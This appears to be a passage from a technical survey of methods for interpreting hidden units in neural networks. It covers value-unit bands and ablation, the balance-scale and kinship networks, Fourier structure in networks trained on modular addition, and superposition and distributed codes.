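| The conclusion has the same sign as the second letter | yes | no |

Berkeley attributed the missing condition to the restricted training set, which never required the network to be sensitive to it. "If A then B; A; therefore not B" meets the other four conditions but is invalid. If the collected features were the network's whole rule, the network would accept this argument.

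It might not actually do so. A new argument can have all the definite features of a band and still land outside it, as unit 3 shows, so the only way to find out is to present such arguments and record the answers. A held-out sample is useful here because none of the original 576 arguments required the missing condition, so testing the rule on them could not show whether that condition matters.

### Why ranked weights mislead for value units

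The band procedure does not use input weights, which can be misleading for a value unit. Such a unit is off when its net input is either too high or too low, so a large positive weight can turn it off.

Two invented sets of weights show how wrong a ranking can be. Both reproduce hidden unit 8's mean activities using only inputs 3 and 4, a bias and a bell-shaped function centred on zero.

| | Weight of input 3 | Weight of input 4 | Bias | Net input for "or" | Net input for "if … then" | Net input for "not both" |
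|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set P | −0.22 | 1.09 | −0.03 | 1.06 | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| Set Q | −1.90 | −1.09 | 2.15 | 1.06 | −0.84 | 0.25 |
| Activity with either set | | | | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

With set P, input 4 has the largest weight, which is positive, and input 3 has a small negative weight. The code for "or" is input 4 without input 3, and it produces the least activity of the three, although someone used to sigmoid units would conclude from these weights that the unit detects it. With set Q, both weights are negative, and the weight on input 3 is larger in magnitude. Input 3 alone still produces far more activity than input 4 alone, the opposite of what the same reader would expect.

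The two sets also show why changing a weight is useful. Adding 0.25 to the weight of input 3 in set P moves the net input for "not both" from −0.25 to 0, and the activity rises from 0.82 to 1. The same change in set Q moves the net input from 0.25 to 0.5, and the activity drops to 0.46. The bands are identical before the change, so a reader could not predict from them alone whether the activity would rise or fall.

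The same test works on an ordinary unit. In the four-input example, with weights of 4, 3, −6 and 0.5 and a bias of −2, C blocks the unit whatever else is on. Changing C's weight from −6 to −3 should leave C able to block A alone or B alone, but not both together. The unit should therefore switch from off to on for exactly two of the sixteen input patterns, those with A, B and C all on and D either on or off. Changing D's weight from 0.5 to 0 should not switch the unit for any pattern. A reader who ranks the weights correctly but misunderstands the bias will get the first prediction wrong.

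One remedy for value units is to plot the net input, which Gunay's *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (2000) includes as an option for density plots. With set Q, this would put "or" and "if … then" on opposite sides of the centre, although their activities are close together. For the chord unit, it would split the 24 silent chords into 12 with only positive weights and 12 with only negative weights. These groups shift the net input in opposite directions, but the unit's activity and everything computed from it are the same for both.

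### The balance-scale network

A rule can also track a unit's net input closely and still be the wrong rule. In the balance scale task from developmental psychology, a child sees weights on one peg on each side of a beam and predicts which side will go down. The correct method is to calculate the torque on each side by multiplying the number of weights by the peg's distance from the centre, then compare the two.

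In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, Dawson and Zimmerman (2003) trained a network with four hidden value units and two output value units on all 625 problems in which each side has one to five weights on one of five pegs. For each side, five inputs encode the number of weights (three weights turn on the first three inputs), and another five encode the peg, with only the input for that peg turned on. After training, the network answered every problem correctly.

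No hidden unit responded to weight alone or distance alone. Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that a hidden unit can't multiply two inputs, so it must add weight and distance in some way. They correlated each unit's net input with the difference in torque and with an additive rule, which adds the number of weights to the peg number on each side and takes the difference. The absolute correlations were 0.92, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92 with torque, and 0.97, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97 with the additive rule. They concluded that the units compute the additive rule, each responding to a different range of its results, and that the rule gives the correct answer to every problem.

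Comparing the sums of weight and distance does not always give the same answer as comparing torques. One weight on peg 5 and two weights on peg 4 both have a sum of 6, but their torques are 5 and 8. The sum rule gets 52 of the 625 problems wrong. It predicts balance in 40 problems where the beam tips, predicts the wrong side in 8, and predicts a tip in 4 where the beam balances. Replacing the network with this rule would lower accuracy from 100% to about 92%.

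This also means that the hidden units can't be using the additive rule alone. If their net inputs depended only on the difference between the two sums, the network would give the same answer to every problem with equal sums, even though some of those problems balance and others tip. The small departures from the rule, which look like noise beside a correlation of 0.97, must carry information needed to tell these problems apart.

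The higher correlations with the additive rule are not evidence for that rule over torque, because they would be higher whatever connection weights the network had learned. Each input depends on only one of four quantities (left weight, left peg, right weight or right peg), so any net input is a sum of four separate effects. Over the full set of problems, the correlation of any such sum with the torque difference is exactly 3/√10, or about 0.949, times its correlation with the additive rule. This ratio reproduces the published figures, since 0.97 × 0.949 = 0.92 and 0.92 × 0.949 = 0.87.

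A unit could also compare the torques exactly by adding. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the net input would need to add log(weight) and log(peg number) for one side and subtract them for the other. This net input would also have a correlation of 0.97 with the additive rule, so the correlations can't distinguish the two rules, but the input weights could. Under the additive rule, each extra weight on the scale changes the net input by the same amount. Under the logarithmic rule, going from one weight to two changes it by 0.69, while going from four to five changes it by only 0.22. The four units may follow neither rule exactly.

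### Whether the network uses the bands

A band is a set of activities that a unit produced on the training patterns. Later units receive only the activity, not the researcher's label for the band, so the difference between two bands may be real and easy to name without affecting the network's answer. In the logic network, the activities of hidden unit 8 for "or" and "if … then" differ by 0.08 on average. With an output weight of 1, that would change an output unit's net input by only 0.08. Other hidden units may also carry information about the connective, as band B of unit 3 does.

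Ablation addresses this objection, provided that the reader predicts the errors first. Ablating a unit usually means holding its activity at zero. If unit 8 matters because it encodes the connective, ablating it should mostly disrupt "not both" arguments, where its activity falls by 0.82. It should hardly affect "or" arguments, where its activity falls by only 0.03. If the errors instead fell mainly on "or" arguments, or on arguments with a particular letter, the reading would be wrong or at least incomplete.

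Few errors on "or" arguments would not show that the unit is irrelevant to them, because its normal activity there is already close to zero. Holding the unit at its overall mean of 0.32 is no better, because that value lies between the bands and is unlike any of the three the output units normally receive. A more informative intervention is to give the unit the activity of another band, for example by presenting an "if … then" argument while holding unit 8 at 0.03, its usual value for "or". If no answers change, the network doesn't depend on the distinction between those bands, however clearly it shows in the density plot. If the network starts to treat these arguments as though they contained "or", the label describes something the network uses.

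*Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) examines a network trained on a version of Hinton's kinship task with six families and 312 questions. Two of the six hidden units identify the family. Unit 0 has a separate band for each family. Unit 4 has separate bands for families 1, 5 and 6 and a shared band for the other three. Piercey and Dawson predict that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the correct family in the output for questions about family 5, even though one of unit 4's bands contains only those questions.

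The output units in this network are also value units, which helps to explain why. Suppose the two hidden units contribute 0.6 and −0.6 to an output unit centred on zero. These cancel, so the output is 1. Without one of them, the net input is 0.6 from the centre and the output falls to 0.32. A person reading the plot can therefore identify a family perfectly from a band even when the output units need a second signal to classify it.

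The number of errors after an ablation depends on the cut-off for a correct output. Piercey and Dawson trained their network until every output was at least 0.9 where the target was 1 and at most 0.1 where it was 0. By that standard, an output that drops from 0.95 to 0.85 when the target is 1 becomes an error, though it would still be correct with a cut-off of 0.5. Removing a unit often shifts outputs part of the way, so two people could run the same ablation and disagree about whether the unit matters. Reporting the size of the change in each output, along with the error count, avoids this.

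An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, since another hidden unit may perform the same function. Ablating both units can show whether it does. An ablation with the expected effect is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the network depends on something the unit computes, which the label may not fully describe.

That requires replacing the unit with its rule. For unit 8, the reader would disconnect its inputs and set its activity to 0.03, 0.11 or 0.82 according to the connective, then run all 576 arguments. If accuracy holds, the variation within each band doesn't matter to the answer. The reader could then replace the activities of all ten hidden units at once with the means of their bands. If accuracy falls, some band contains differences that affect the answer, and restoring the original activities one unit at a time will help find it.

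## Why ranked weights fail on modular addition

The tests in the previous section all start from a proposed interpretation of a unit, which usually comes from ranking the unit's input weights. In networks trained on modular addition, the ranking may not suggest any interpretation, even though each unit's weights follow a simple formula.

The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 13, the answer for 7 and 9 is 3, the remainder when 16 is divided by 13. The network receives a and b as separate one-hot groups of p inputs each, and it has one output unit for each possible answer.

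### A unit with periodic weights

Training on this task gives most hidden units weights that rise and fall in regular waves. The activity of a ReLU unit is roughly

h = relu(u(cos(wa + s₁) + cos(wb + s₂))), with w = 2πf/p

The frequency f is the number of complete waves that fit into the p inputs. It is the same for a and b, but the phases s₁ and s₂, which shift each wave sideways, usually differ. The output weights follow a third wave of the same frequency, cos(wc + s₁ + s₂) for the answer c. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) checked this pattern in networks with p = 97 and 256 hidden units, trained from 15 random starts. In every unit with a clear wave, all three waves had the same frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases.

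Suppose that p = 13, f = 5 and both phases are zero. The weights from a are then cos(2π·5a/13):

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.89 | −0.97 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.75 |

The five strongest positive inputs are 0, 5, 8, 3 and 10, and the two most negative are 4 and 9. Both groups mix odd and even numbers, and small and large ones. The first four positive inputs are all Fibonacci numbers, but so is 1, which has a weight of −0.75.

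Now sort the inputs by the remainder of 5a after division by 13:

| 5a mod 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The same 13 weights now form one smooth wave. Ranking hid it because the inputs lie on a circle, and ranking flattens the circle onto a line. Inputs 5 and 8 have equal weights, so they are neighbours in the ranked list, but they lie on opposite slopes of the wave. The original order also hides the wave, because there it repeats every 2.6 inputs, so consecutive weights jump from one part of it to another. The five strongest inputs are the whole numbers closest to multiples of 2.6.

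*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) gives a general rule for finding the smooth order. The step from each input to the next is the modular inverse of f, the number whose product with f leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For f = 5 and p = 13, the step is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40 = 3 × 13 + 1. Starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 8 modulo 13 gives the order in the second table. The paper calls a run of neighbours in this order an "approximate coset", and the seven inputs with positive weights (2, 10, 5, 0, 8, 3 and 11) form one.

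Ranking can still work if the frequency divides the modulus. With p = 66 and f = 11, the wave repeats every six inputs, so the multiples of 6 all tie for the largest weight and a reader would quickly notice them.

A smooth reordering is weak evidence by itself. Any 13 numbers can form a single hump if the largest goes in the middle and the others go on either side in descending order. The evidence is stronger here because multiplying by f gives only six orders, not counting reversals, and the same order also smooths the weights from b and the output weights.

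### How several units produce the answer

One unit's activity isn't enough to determine the answer. In the example, with u = 1, the pairs (0, 0), (5, 8) and (4, 9) all have the answer 0, but the unit's activities are 2.00, 1.77 and 0. The pairs (0, 5) and (0, 8) have different answers but the same activity, 1.89. If this were the only hidden unit and the output units had no biases, the network would give the same answer whenever the unit was on, because changing the unit's activity scales all the outputs by the same factor.

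The way units combine is easiest to see if each unit squares its net input instead of applying a ReLU. Write α for wa + s₁ and β for wb + s₂, and leave out the factor u. Then

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

The term cos(α + β) contains the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight for answer c gives

cos(α + β)·cos(wc + s₁ + s₂) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2s₁ + 2s₂)

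The phases cancel in the first term on the right, which is largest when c is the correct remainder. If the two phases vary independently across units, the phase of every other term in the output also varies, so over many units those terms largely cancel while the first term accumulates.

Three squaring units are enough for p = 13. Suppose they all have f = 5, their phases are 0°, 60° and 120°, and each unit uses the same phase for a and b. The table shows what they contribute to five of the 13 outputs when a = 1 and b = 2.

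| Unit | Answer 0 | Answer 3 | Answer 6 | Answer 8 | Answer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0° | 0.394 | 0.224 | −0.140 | 0.349 | 0.048 |
| Phase 60° | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Phase 120° | −0.180 | 0.154 | 0.355 | −0.014 | 0.287 |
| Total | 0.214 | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.334 | 0.334 |

No single unit contributes most to the correct answer, 3, but the total is largest there. Because each unit uses the same phase for a and b, the total simplifies to 3cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor is never zero when p is odd, so the correct answer always has the highest total. However, its lead is very small when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 0 and 4, it is nearly 70 times smaller than for two equal numbers.

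Using several frequencies fixes this weakness, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a network with p = 59. Accuracy was 32.8% when only one frequency was kept in the representation of the inputs, and 91.4% with three. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of p.

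ReLU units can do the same job. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, treat each unit's contribution as a thin rectangle under a curve. As the number of units with evenly spread phases grows, the total area approaches an integral:

∫ relu(cos(w(a + b)/2 + s))·cos(wc + 2s) ds = ⅔cos(w(a + b − c)), for s from −π to π

Yip and colleagues worked this out for one network and confirmed that their results held for 150 others.

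A network trained on modular addition can stay accurate when its activation function is changed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with p = 23 and 512 hidden units, then replaced the ReLU with other functions of its input z without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z², but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with z or z³. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms cancel across units with evenly spread phases, so the network depends on the |z|/2 terms.

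### What stays the same between networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, first worked out this kind of solution in detail. They studied a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, trained on modular addition with p = 113. It represented numbers as sines and cosines at five main frequencies and combined them using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. For each of 433 of its 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing every frequency except those five reduced it.

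*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the weights of a network with one hidden layer of squaring units. The weights are the three waves described above, with random phases that satisfy the sum rule. The network needs no training, and its accuracy improves as the hidden layer gets wider. Gromov found that trained networks reach similar weights.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether all networks learn the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies waves from a and b, and the outputs follow cos(w(a + b − c)). In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the representations of the two numbers and uses absolute values, which multiplies the outputs by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues kept one frequency at a time in one of their networks, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation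 in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention mechanism could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, which finds the answer by intersecting approximate cosets at several frequencies. They found similar waves in the first hidden layer of both kinds of network. Their argument is compatible with the other paper, which compares detailed calculations rather than the general strategy. A wave in the input weights therefore does not distinguish a clock from a pizza. Telling them apart requires checking whether the outputs depend on a − b.

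The number of frequencies also varies. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer tend to use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that partly explains why. It shows that a network with enough squaring units must use all these frequencies to achieve the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers. When McCracken and colleagues added a second hidden layer or a trainable representation of the inputs, the number dropped sharply, and they don't know why.

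He et al. found that each unit's random starting weights determine which frequency it learns. Several frequencies grow at once within a unit, and the one that starts with a large magnitude and well-matched phases outgrows the rest. A given unit can therefore learn different frequencies in different runs, even when the runs arrive at the same formula. The trained units also had nearly equal weight magnitudes, so ranking whole units by size would have been no more informative than ranking their inputs.

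The shape of the waves is less settled. Swaroop's ReLU units had nearly square waves, with most weights close to one of two values. In a ranked list, about half the inputs would be nearly tied at the top, and small differences would decide their order. Swaroop suggests that ReLU units tend towards square waves, partly because hand-built ReLU networks were more accurate with them. But the activation function can't be the whole explanation, because the units trained by He and colleagues were also ReLUs and their weights followed cosines almost perfectly.

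Swaroop also replaced all the weights in his trained networks with ideal waves at the frequencies and phases he had measured. The original networks answered 99.98% of new questions correctly. The replacements scored 99.92% with square input waves and 99.96% with cosines. These results support the measured frequencies and phases but don't establish the shape of the waves.

A second set of networks, trained with 30% of the labels wrong, answered only 0.40% of new questions correctly, yet their replacements with square input waves scored 95.8%. The weights therefore contained most of the information needed for the right algorithm. But a replacement that succeeds where the network fails doesn't describe what the network does. The same problem arises with Towell and Shavlik's rules, some of which solved cases that their networks got wrong.

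### Finding the right order

If the inputs have a natural cyclic order, the simplest method is a Fourier transform. For each frequency k, it multiplies the weight for each input a by cos(2πka/p) and sums the results, then does the same with sin(2πka/p). The strength of that frequency is the square root of the sum of the two squared totals, and the ratio of the totals gives the phase. For the example unit, the strength is 6.5 at k = 5 and zero at the other five frequencies. The modular inverse of 5 then gives the order.

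A unit with random weights also has a strongest frequency, so the analyst needs a standard for comparison. Swaroop divided each unit's peak strength by its average strength. Random weights usually scored between 2 and 3, and he counted units above 7.5 as periodic. Silencing all the other units changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. His threshold works for p = 97 but is too high for small networks, since even a perfect cosine scores only 6 when p = 13.

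A Fourier transform also fails if the inputs are in the wrong order for the task. Gromov shows that for a² + b², the weights follow cos(wa² + s) instead of cos(wa + s). With p = 13, f = 5 and s = 0, the transform finds all six frequencies, and the strongest is only 1.7 times the weakest. Sorting the inputs by a² mod p makes the wave visible.

For multiplication, the useful order for the non-zero numbers comes from repeatedly doubling 1 and taking the remainder after dividing by 13: 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, so the task becomes addition modulo 12. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a formula for weights that solve modular multiplication and reports that trained networks learn similar weights.

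A plot can sometimes reveal the order even if the analyst doesn't know the arithmetic. The analyst plots each number's weight in the a group against its weight in the b group. Since the two waves have the same frequency, the points lie on an ellipse unless the phases differ by 0° or 180°, and following the ellipse around gives the order. The analyst only needs to know which inputs in the two groups stand for the same number. The two sets of weights can also come from two units with the same frequency and different phases.

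Singular vectors extend this idea to many units. They are the directions in which the weights of the whole layer vary most, and calculating them doesn't require ordering the inputs. A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency span a plane, in which the inputs form a circle. Zhong and colleagues found such circles using principal components, which are closely related to singular vectors. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) matches the singular vectors of a network's output weights to individual frequencies.

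This works best when a few frequencies dominate and differ in strength. If all the frequencies are about equally strong, as in the networks of He and colleagues, no direction stands out and the singular vectors can mix several frequencies. The analyst first has to group the units, for example by looking for pairs whose weights form an ellipse. Frequencies are easier to extract from bilinear networks trained on the same task, which a later section covers.

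The task's symmetry can suggest what to look for before training. Adding 1 to a always moves the answer forward by 1. Fourier waves suit this symmetry because shifting one by a step changes its phase but not its frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training examples. For each value of a, they tabulate how often each combination of b and the answer occurs. The table for a = 1 pairs every b with b + 1, the table for a = 2 pairs it with b + 2, and so on. The patterns that all these shifts preserve, apart from a constant factor, are the Fourier waves. They also used the method to predict the frequency that networks learn on XOR, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each unit also ended up with a single frequency on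 a task that adds pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and the other modulo 5.

Some tasks have no known symmetry. As Gromov points out, most possible p × p tables of answers are random, and a network can't generalise from a table that has no pattern. Real tasks may lie anywhere between such a table and modular addition. Without a known symmetry, the analyst can still plot pairs of units, calculate singular vectors and repeat both on shuffled weights to see how much apparent structure arises by chance. The analyst should then test any structure found this way on units, or a second training run, not used to find it.

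If no order passes, the unit may belong to a code spread over many units (covered in the next section), or its weights may have no short description. In either case, it is better to leave the unit unnamed and report its activity on every input and the errors the network makes without it.

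## Features spread over units, and units that carry several features

Some hidden units stay unnamed even after a reader has tried every sensible order for their inputs. The reason may be the assumption that each unit stands for one feature and each feature has one unit. A unit may instead be polysemantic, meaning that it carries several unrelated features. A feature may also be spread over several units in a distributed code, so that no single unit's weights describe it.

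A polysemantic unit has strong connections to unrelated inputs. In a distributed code, several units have strong connections to the same input, each alongside a different set of other inputs. The two problems often occur together but can occur separately. For example, the half-strength copies that Hinton noticed in his networks divide one feature between two units without giving either unit a second feature.

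### Three colours on two units

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example that stores three colours on two units. Suppose each unit simply outputs its weighted sum.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 looks like a detector for red, and unit 2 seems to tell green from blue. Neither unit stands for green, but an output unit can still detect green by using the green column, −0.50 and 0.87, as its weights. Its net input is then 1 for green and −0.5 for red or blue.

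Storing more features than there are units is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with each other. When red and green are both on, their detectors each receive 0.5 instead of 1. When all three colours are on, both hidden units are at zero, just as they are when no colour is on. Superposition therefore works best when few features are on at once.

If a layer must represent more features than it has units, some units have to carry more than one. This can also happen when the layer has enough units for each feature to have its own, as in several of the networks below.

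### The later kinship network

Piercey and Dawson examined a distributed code in their kinship network, whose six families have identical trees. The inputs encode each person's family and generation, which Hinton's one-hot groups do not. Nine binary inputs describe a person: three for the family, one for sex, two for the generation and three to distinguish people of the same generation. Another 12 inputs name the relationship, and nine output units give the answer in the same code used for the input person. A hidden unit that responds to family is therefore responding to a feature that the inputs already supply.

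Two of the hidden units, 0 and 4, encode the family. The other four encode positions in the tree, regardless of family. Most of their bands contain questions that seem to have little in common. For instance, one band of unit 1 contains questions about Margaret's husband, Arthur's wife and Victoria's brother.

The table shows where "Who is Victoria's father?" falls. "Victoria" here means the person in her position in any of the six families.

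| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | None asks for an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | 12 | They ask for Victoria's father or mother |
| 3 | 36 | They ask for the spouse of Andrew or Christine, or for a parent of Victoria or James |
| 5 | 156 | The answer is male |

Piercey and Dawson treat each of these bands as indicating a set of people. Christopher, the correct answer, is the only person in all four sets, though no single band identifies him. If the question asks for Victoria's mother instead, only unit 5 changes band, and Penelope becomes the only person in all four sets. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, in which several broadly tuned units together specify something precise.

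Sorting the questions by answer simplifies their table of bands. They found no definite features for unit 2's band of 240 questions, but it contains exactly the questions whose answer is not one of the four grandparents. The other 72 questions fall into four bands. Two contain only questions whose answer is Christopher or Penelope, and the other two contain only questions whose answer is Andrew or Christine. Unit 2 therefore identifies the couple, unit 5 the sex, and units 0 and 4 the family. For this question, units 1 and 3 do not narrow the intersection of sets any further, although the output units may still need their activity to reach the right net input.

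This makes unit 2 easier to name than Piercey and Dawson's list of features suggests, but it supports their main point. Unit 2 can't distinguish Christopher from Penelope, and it doesn't respond to the family at all. A person's identity exists only in the pattern over several units.

### Whether readable bands are symbols

Piercey and Dawson published this analysis as part of a dispute about symbols. In a symbolic theory of thought, separate symbols stand for concepts, and rules combine the symbols according to their form. Paul Smolensky had argued in 1988 that neural networks use "subsymbols" instead. A single subsymbol does not correspond to an ordinary concept, and many are needed to represent what one symbol would.

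Berkeley thought that the logic network narrowed the gap between symbols and subsymbols. Its bands had ordinary descriptions, such as the connective in the first premise. He also pointed out that a band can be interpreted only by considering many activations together, since a single dot on a density plot has no obvious meaning. Under the broad definition of "symbol" that Vera and Simon used in 1993, such bands count as symbols, and the two differ less than the literature suggested.

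Piercey and Dawson replied that the logic network was unusual, because bands in most value-unit networks don't correspond to items in a symbolic theory. Their stronger objection was that Berkeley had considered what the bands represent but not how the network combines them. Each family unit, for example, has bands with a clear meaning, such as "family 5", but the output units add the two units' contributions as numbers instead of copying a label from one unit into the answer.

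Because the output units are value units, the same contribution from a band raises an output when it cancels the rest of the net input and lowers it when there is nothing to cancel. The band's description is the same in both cases. A symbol in a logical formula doesn't normally change its effect in this way.

Defenders of the liberal view can answer with Vera and Simon's claim that a set of if-then rules can describe any link between a situation and an action. Piercey and Dawson's own account, in which the network intersects sets of people, sounds much like such a rule. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "symbol" should refer to a level of description or to a mechanism. Someone interpreting weights doesn't have to settle that question, but still has to find out how the output units combine the bands.

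### Distributed codes with units to spare

The kinship network had only six hidden units, but a network with far more units than it needs can also have a distributed code. Bullinaria gave his text-to-sound network 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required. He wanted to model reading problems after brain damage, so he needed a network that would get worse gradually as he removed parts of it. Removing any one hidden unit or connection had very little effect.

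Each hidden unit in this network received 338 inputs, one for each of 26 letters in 13 positions. Bullinaria looked for patterns in the units' joint activity rather than trying to name the units from their input weights. He found that spare units made it easy to identify patterns that the network did not use.

One method he tried was discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of hidden activities that best separates two groups. He applied it to words with a long i, as in "pint", and a short i, as in "hit". With 160 examples the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when he assigned the examples to the groups at random, because with 300 activities to combine, the method could fit any grouping of so few cases. With all 511 examples from the training data, the separation score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. Even then, the weighted sum misclassified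 new words that the network pronounced correctly.

The output weights define the weighted sums of hidden activities that the network uses. Bullinaria therefore projected the hidden activities onto the output weights for each sound, which gives that output unit's net input without its bias. In this projection, exceptions such as "pint" fell on the correct side of the boundary but close to it. When he repeated the discriminant analysis with 14,766 words and invented words, the direction it found was still 113° from that of the output weights. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle was 24°.

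He also described a simpler model, from work with Nick Chater, in which the importance of single units depends on network size. In the smallest networks, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution whose removal would reverse an output. In networks with more than about 150 hidden units, no pattern did. A test that removes one unit at a time would therefore find many important units in the small networks and few or none in the large ones, although both perform the same task.

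### When every weight has one of two values

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks in which no ranking of a unit's input weights could reveal its function. The task was to compute the AND of every pair of 100 binary inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. There are 4,950 pairs, and the standard network had 1,000 hidden ReLU units.

Within each hidden unit, the weights settled close to one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25 in relative terms. Roughly three quarters of the inputs had the positive value, with no visible pattern. Ranking one unit's inputs by weight would therefore give about 75 nearly tied inputs followed by another 25 or so that are also nearly tied, with small differences deciding the order within each group.

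To see how the network computes A AND B, we have to sort the hidden units into classes by their weights from A and B. The table gives the activity of each class of units when the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

| Weight from A | Weight from B | Share of units | Neither on | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
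| −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the average activities of the first and last classes, subtracting those of the middle two, and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output weights learned in training closely match this combination. For a different pair of inputs, the same 1,000 units fall into a different set of four classes, so every hidden unit contributes to every output.

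Interference from other inputs mostly cancels. Suppose A is on, B is off and two other inputs are on. The first two classes have the same weight from A, and B contributes nothing, so their average activities are equal if each has many units. The same is true of the last two classes, so the result still averages 0. With A, B and one other input on, the result averages 1.05 instead of 1. The remaining error is random variation from having a limited number of units. Newgas estimates that its variance is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of hidden units. For a fixed s, four times as many units would halve the typical error.

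The network used this shared arrangement even when it had enough hidden units to give each pair its own. Newgas suggests that weight decay favours spreading a calculation as widely as possible. The arrangement works only when few inputs are active at once. When ten or more of the 100 were on, training started to produce cruder solutions, such as outputs that rose with the number of active inputs in the pair. Newgas also thinks weights with exactly two values are unlikely outside toy models. The output weights still followed a similar pattern when he froze the input weights at random values and trained only the output weights.

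That last result is a reason for caution when reading information out of groups of units. The same four classes can also yield "exactly one of A and B" by adding the averages of the two middle classes, subtracting twice the average of the last, and multiplying the result by 20/3. A detector trained for this function would succeed even though the network never had to compute it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that decoding a feature does not establish that later units use it.

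Researchers have also disagreed about whether small trained networks compute more functions than they have units. In one test, a network with 50 hidden units must apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which are active at once. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) concludes that networks trained on this task probably do not. Its argument, according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), was that networks trained on squared error largely exploited a term that mixes the inputs.

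*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changed the training loss to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. The resulting network gave each feature its own code, a small set of hidden units. Networks with similar hand-designed codes came within 10% to 20% of the trained network's loss, which is good evidence that the trained network uses such codes. The result also suggests that how a network represents features depends on how it is trained.

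### Reading a code from the signs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit recovered such codes directly from the weights, relying mostly on each weight's sign rather than its size.

The main example is a network with 16 binary inputs, x₀ to x₁₅, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. The inputs were paired at random, and the network was trained to turn its output on when both inputs in at least one pair were on. One of the eight pairs was x₃ and x₁₁.

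1. Separate the hidden units with positive output weights, which support the answer "true", from those with negative ones.
2. Among the supporting units, list those that receive a positive weight from x₃. They are units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.
3. Make the same list for every other input. The list for x₁₁ is the same, so these two inputs belong together.
4. Check the biases. They are clearly negative, which points to an AND rather than an OR.
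5. Look at the overlap with other codes. The pair x₉ and x₁₃ uses units 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the pair x₅ and x₁₂ uses units 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15.

Unit 4 responds to four different pairs, so its list of strong connections looks jumbled. The list is informative only when read alongside the other units in each code.

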